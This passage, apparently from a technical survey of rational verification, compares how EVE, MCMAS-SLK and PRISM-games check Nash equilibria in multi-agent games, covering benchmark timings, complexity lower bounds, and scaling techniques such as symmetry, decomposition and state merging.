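| Servers | States | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
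|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.24 | 1.7 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.43 | 27 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.5 | 548 | 3,258 |
| 5 | 32 | 36 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |
| 6 | 64 | 634 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |
| 7 | 128 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |

The comparison overstates EVE's advantage. The other two tools cannot solve E-Nash directly, so the researchers had to add two extra agents to each game. On the simpler question of whether any equilibrium exists, PRALINE took 10 seconds for five servers and EVE took 2.3 seconds. For eight servers, EVE took 78 minutes.

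EVE took about 18 times as long to solve E-Nash with six servers as with five. At that rate, a computer ten times as fast would handle at most one more server in the same time.

Another experiment shows how the formula affects running time. Two robots start in opposite corners of a grid with obstacles, and each tries to reach the other's corner. The property is that they never occupy the same square. EVE took an average of 1.6 seconds to solve E-Nash on a four-by-four grid, 22.5 on a five-by-five grid and 32 on a six-by-six grid. Gutierrez and colleagues attribute the big jump between four and five to the time EVE needs to build the automaton for a longer formula. The formula grows because it compares the robots' positions bit by bit, and each coordinate needs three bits instead of two on the five-by-five grid. A designer could avoid this by adding a crash flag to the model and checking G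 ¬crash, which has a two-state automaton.

### MCMAS-SLK

MCMAS-SLK is an extension of the MCMAS model checker and is more general than EVE. It takes a model of the agents and a formula of strategy logic with knowledge, a language that can refer to policies and to what agents know. The existence of a Nash equilibrium is then a single formula, roughly

$$\exists x_1 \dots \exists x_n \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(\neg\gamma_i(x) \rightarrow \forall y_i\; \neg\gamma_i(x_{-i}, y_i)\bigr),$$

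where $\gamma_i(x)$ means that agent $i$'s goal holds under the joint policy $x$. If a goal fails, it must also fail under every alternative policy $y_i$. The tool reports whether the formula is true in the model. A user can express other kinds of equilibrium in the same language without needing a new algorithm.

MCMAS-SLK considers only stationary policies, because the problem is undecidable for agents that have both memory and a partial view. This restriction can cause it to miss equilibria. In one of Gutierrez and colleagues' tests, a 12-state game had an equilibrium that needs memory, and EVE and PRALINE found an equilibrium but MCMAS did not.

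This generality also makes checking slower. In *Iterated Boolean Games for Rational Verification*, Gao, Gutierrez and Wooldridge used MCMAS with strategy logic on games with only two agents. MCMAS finished within ten minutes on systems with a few dozen states. It could handle up to 10,000 states in that time only when X ("in the next state") was the sole temporal operator, which restricts each formula to a fixed number of rounds ahead.

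### PRISM-games

PRISM-games is the only one of the three that handles chance. The user writes a Markov game as a set of modules whose rules have probabilities, and gives each agent an objective, such as the probability of reaching a target or an expected reward. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) describes how the tool builds the entire game before analysing it.

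For objectives with a time limit, PRISM-games uses backward induction. In the one-shot game at each state, it looks for the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff. It then returns the agents' payoffs and a joint policy that achieves them.

When the sender and receiver have one round left and have delivered two of three blocks, each succeeds with probability 0.9 if both communicate, and both fail otherwise. Both communicating and both idling are equilibria of this one-shot game, and PRISM-games selects the first. For delivery within ten rounds, it would report a success probability of 0.995 but not the equilibrium in which both agents idle. The tool therefore shows how good an equilibrium can be, but safety arguments usually require the worst-case equilibrium.

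Selecting the best equilibrium at every state also leaves out some threats. Suppose two sellers set prices once and then choose a communication protocol. In the pricing round, each earns 3 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If one seller undercuts the other, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. In the second round, each earns 2 if both encrypt, 1 if neither does, and nothing if they differ. The sellers can fix prices by agreeing to encrypt only if both prices were high. A seller that undercuts gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in the second, so neither benefits from deviating. This joint policy is subgame-perfect because "neither encrypts" is itself an equilibrium of the second round. But PRISM-games selects "both encrypt" whatever the prices were, so it finds only the low prices and would miss this case of price-fixing.

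For objectives without a time limit, PRISM-games repeats the calculation until the values almost stop changing. As *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) acknowledges, this does not guarantee that the result is within any particular distance of the true value. If a robot reaches its target with probability one in ten million per round, it will almost surely get there eventually, but successive estimates differ by at most one ten-millionth. A program that stops when the change falls below one millionth would stop at once and report a probability close to zero.

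Equilibrium checking without a time limit also requires that every agent's objective be settled with probability 1, whatever the agents do. The goal F delivered does not meet this requirement, because the sender and receiver can idle forever.

### What limits PRISM-games

With more than two agents, solving the one-shot games becomes the slowest step. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) describes a method that goes through every set of actions each agent could play with positive probability. An agent with five actions has $2^5 - 1 = 31$ such sets, so three agents have $31^3 = 29{,}791$ combinations. A logic solver quickly rules out many of these combinations, and a numerical optimiser examines the rest. The optimiser took 97 minutes on one test game of this size. A Markov game can require solving a one-shot game at every state in every round.

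These are some of the paper's results for complete Markov games:

| Game | Agents | Actions per agent | States | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending packets before a deadline | 4 | 2 | 1,472,612 | 819 |
| Investing in a public good | 4 | 3 | 399,980 | 100 |
| Investing in a public good | 5 | 3 | 59,294 | 2,291 |
| Sharing a radio channel | 4 | 2 | 15,936 | 3,581 |

The number of states is a poor guide to running time. The radio game has about one per cent as many states as the packet game but took more than four times as long. Building the packet game took only 29 seconds.

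Checking small models can still give useful results. In one case study, three agents each hold part of a secret and toss biased coins to decide when to send their parts to the others. If two agents follow the protocol strictly, a rational third agent cheats once the coin's probability of heads reaches 0.5, which agrees with an earlier theoretical analysis. If one of the other two is faulty, the rational agent starts cheating at 0.4.

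### Newer extensions

PRISM-games can also look for correlated equilibria, which is much faster than looking for Nash equilibria because linear programming finds the best one at each state. In *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022), a packet-sending game with four agents and 68,689 states took 1,043 seconds for Nash equilibria and 59 seconds for correlated ones. The largest game, with five agents and 1.8 million states, took 82 minutes. The linear program still has one unknown per joint action, so its size grows exponentially with the number of agents.

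The same extension can look for fair equilibria, which minimise the difference between the agents' payoffs. This search was often slower, and for the five-agent game it exceeded the two-hour limit.

He and Parker built their January 2026 method for uncertain transition probabilities into PRISM-games. Parker also describes an extension to agents that use neural networks for tasks such as perception. A network might label a camera image "obstacle" or "no obstacle", and the verification tool works out how the agent should act on that label. This is easier than verifying an agent whose whole policy is a network. But if the images vary continuously, the tool has to divide them into regions on which the network's output is constant, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the network's size.

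### Do the worst-case bounds matter?

A bad worst case doesn't always make an algorithm impractical. Modern solvers for logical satisfiability, an NP-complete problem, routinely handle industrial inputs with millions of variables. PRISM-games can solve its linear programs with the simplex method, which takes exponential time in the worst case but performs well on average. In equilibrium checking, the doubly exponential complexity also comes from the formulas, and people write short formulas. For example, the goal "gossip infinitely often" has a two-state automaton.

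The gossip benchmark tests this argument directly because its formulas are short. EVE still ran out of time on E-Nash with seven servers and 128 states. The short formulas made the doubly exponential bound irrelevant, but the number of states doubled with each added server and the number of transitions tripled. EVE may also have to try every possible set of winners.

The comparison with satisfiability solvers is also weaker than it looks. Those solvers do well on inputs with a structure they can exploit, but can fail on random or cryptographic inputs with only a few hundred variables. Researchers have tested them on very large collections of industrial problems, whereas the equilibrium-checking benchmarks are a handful of small games that the tools' developers chose. These benchmarks therefore provide little evidence of how the tools would perform on a warehouse with 50 robots.

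Learned policies may lack the structure that solvers need. Parker observes that models written by people have high-level structure, but policies computed by verification tools usually don't. Trained networks probably don't either. This matters more for the fixed-policy question and membership, where the policies are part of the input, than for E-Nash and A-Nash, whose input is the game and the agents' goals. Some trained agents do behave very regularly, such as the 100 gamblers whose induced chain had only 100 states.

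### Which barriers are certain?

Some of the limits would survive any future discovery in complexity theory, and others would not.

| Barrier | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidable | E-Nash for nine agents with unlimited memory that maximise their chance of success | Nothing |
| 2EXPTIME-hard | E-Nash with LTL goals | Nothing |
| NEXP-hard | Planning for a team with partial views | Nothing could make it polynomial |
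| PSPACE-hard | E-Nash for deterministic stationary policies | A proof that P = PSPACE |
| NP-hard | Finding whether a one-shot game has an equilibrium with high enough payoffs | A proof that P = NP |
| PPAD-hard | Finding any Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game | A polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD |

PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, because PPAD might have polynomial-time algorithms even if P differs from NP.

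The 2EXPTIME barrier for E-Nash is certain because of the time hierarchy theorem, by which programs with enough extra time can solve more problems. The proof numbers every program and defines a program D that takes a number, runs the corresponding program on that same number for up to an exponential number of steps, and returns the opposite answer. D needs somewhat more than exponential time but far less than doubly exponential time. Any program that always finishes within the exponential limit disagrees with D on its own number, so no such program can solve the same problem as D. With a larger step limit, the same construction gives problems that need close to doubly exponential time. Because E-Nash is 2EXPTIME-hard, each of these problems can be efficiently translated into E-Nash, so a fast algorithm for E-Nash would solve them faster than the theorem allows.

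The theorem does not establish how large an input has to be before the problem becomes hard. If the translation squares the length of the input, for example, the lower bound for E-Nash is only about $2^{2^{\sqrt{n}}}$. For $n = 16$ this is 65,536 steps, whereas $2^{2^n}$ is a number with almost 20,000 digits. A tool could therefore solve every game that people care about in seconds without contradicting the theorem.

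Users also meet barriers that depend on unproved assumptions before they meet the proven ones. PRISM-games spends most of its time looking for the best equilibria of one-shot games. This problem is NP-hard, so it has no efficient general algorithm if P ≠ NP, and it already limits the tool to a few agents.

### Symmetry

If agents are interchangeable, a verifier can record how many agents are in each local state instead of which ones. Ten agents with 20 local states each have about $10^{13}$ joint states, but only

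$$\binom{29}{10} = 20{,}030{,}010$$

ways to distribute the agents over the local states. Researchers call this counter abstraction.

However, identical agents may behave differently in equilibrium. In the packet-sending game, users share a channel, and simultaneous attempts are more likely to fail. When the users minimise their expected sending times, the equilibrium with the lowest total has one user go first and the others take turns. This requires the agents to tell one another apart, which they cannot do if they see only the counts. In the fair equilibrium for two users, both follow the same randomised policy, so a symmetric model can represent it. Results from a verifier that uses symmetry in this way should therefore be taken to cover only equilibria in which identical agents follow identical policies.

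### Decomposition

Decomposition splits the agents into groups and checks each group separately. If ten agents form two groups of five that never interact, the verifier needs two models with 3.2 million states each instead of one with $10^{13}$. If the groups interact, the verifier can use assume-guarantee reasoning. For example, it can prove that group A behaves correctly as long as group B sends at most one message per second, and then prove that B keeps to this limit.

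Equilibria complicate the second proof. Even if B's agents keep to the limit in equilibrium, one of them might gain by breaking it, depending on how A reacts. The verifier must then determine how A behaves when A's assumption is false, which the first proof does not cover. Parker reports that progress on such compositional methods remains limited in probabilistic model checking as a whole.

### Merging equivalent states

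Ordinary model checkers save memory by merging bisimilar states, but this can remove a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose two clients can each ring a bell. If either rings, a server must choose exactly one of them to serve. Each client's goal is to be served, and the server's goal is to serve nobody. In the first version of the game, the two bells sound different, so the state after a ring shows who rang. The server can threaten to serve the client that did not ring. Neither client then gains by ringing, so there is an equilibrium in which the server serves nobody.

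The two states after a ring are bisimilar, because the server has the same choices in both. Merging them gives a second version in which the bells sound the same, so the server cannot tell who rang if policies depend only on past states. Whichever client it plans to serve after a ring then gains by ringing. With deterministic policies, the equilibrium therefore disappears, and the answer to E-Nash for "the server serves nobody" changes from yes to no.

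EVE avoids the problem by letting policies depend on past actions as well as past states, so in both versions the server knows who rang. Gutierrez and colleagues proved that, with such policies, bisimilar games without chance have the same equilibria. In their experiments, EVE found equilibria in both of two bisimilar versions of a three-agent game, while PRALINE and MCMAS, whose policies depend only on states, found none in one version. The right answer depends on whether the real agents can observe one another's actions. If they cannot, a verifier should not merge states that reveal who deviated.

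### Could AI-written proofs help?

An AI system could write a proof about a particular game, and a small, trusted program such as the Lean proof checker could check it. The AI system need not be reliable, because the checker rejects faulty proofs. OpenAI's proof of the PCP for PPAD conjecture shows that AI systems can already find difficult proofs in this field.

A proof can also cover games that are too large to list. For the sender and receiver, model checking treats each number of blocks separately. But the argument for three blocks works for any number $n$ and any loss rate $p$ below 1, with $(1-p)^n$ in place of $0.9^3$, so it proves that an equilibrium with delivery exists even for a billion blocks. An AI system might find a good way to decompose a warehouse, or a simple rule that guarantees no robot gains by deviating.

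Such proofs cannot remove the worst-case bounds. If every "yes" answer to E-Nash with LTL goals had a polynomial-length proof that a program could check in polynomial time, E-Nash would be in NP. This is impossible because E-Nash with LTL goals is 2EXPTIME-hard, and NP is contained in EXPTIME, which is provably smaller than 2EXPTIME. For some games, even the shortest proof exceeds polynomial length or takes more than polynomial time to check, however capable the system that writes it.

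The limit is stricter for the undecidable versions, where any proof system that proves only true statements leaves some equilibria without a proof. If every true "yes" had a proof, a program could confirm it by listing all proofs, but no algorithm can confirm every "yes" in Ummels and Wojtczak's games.
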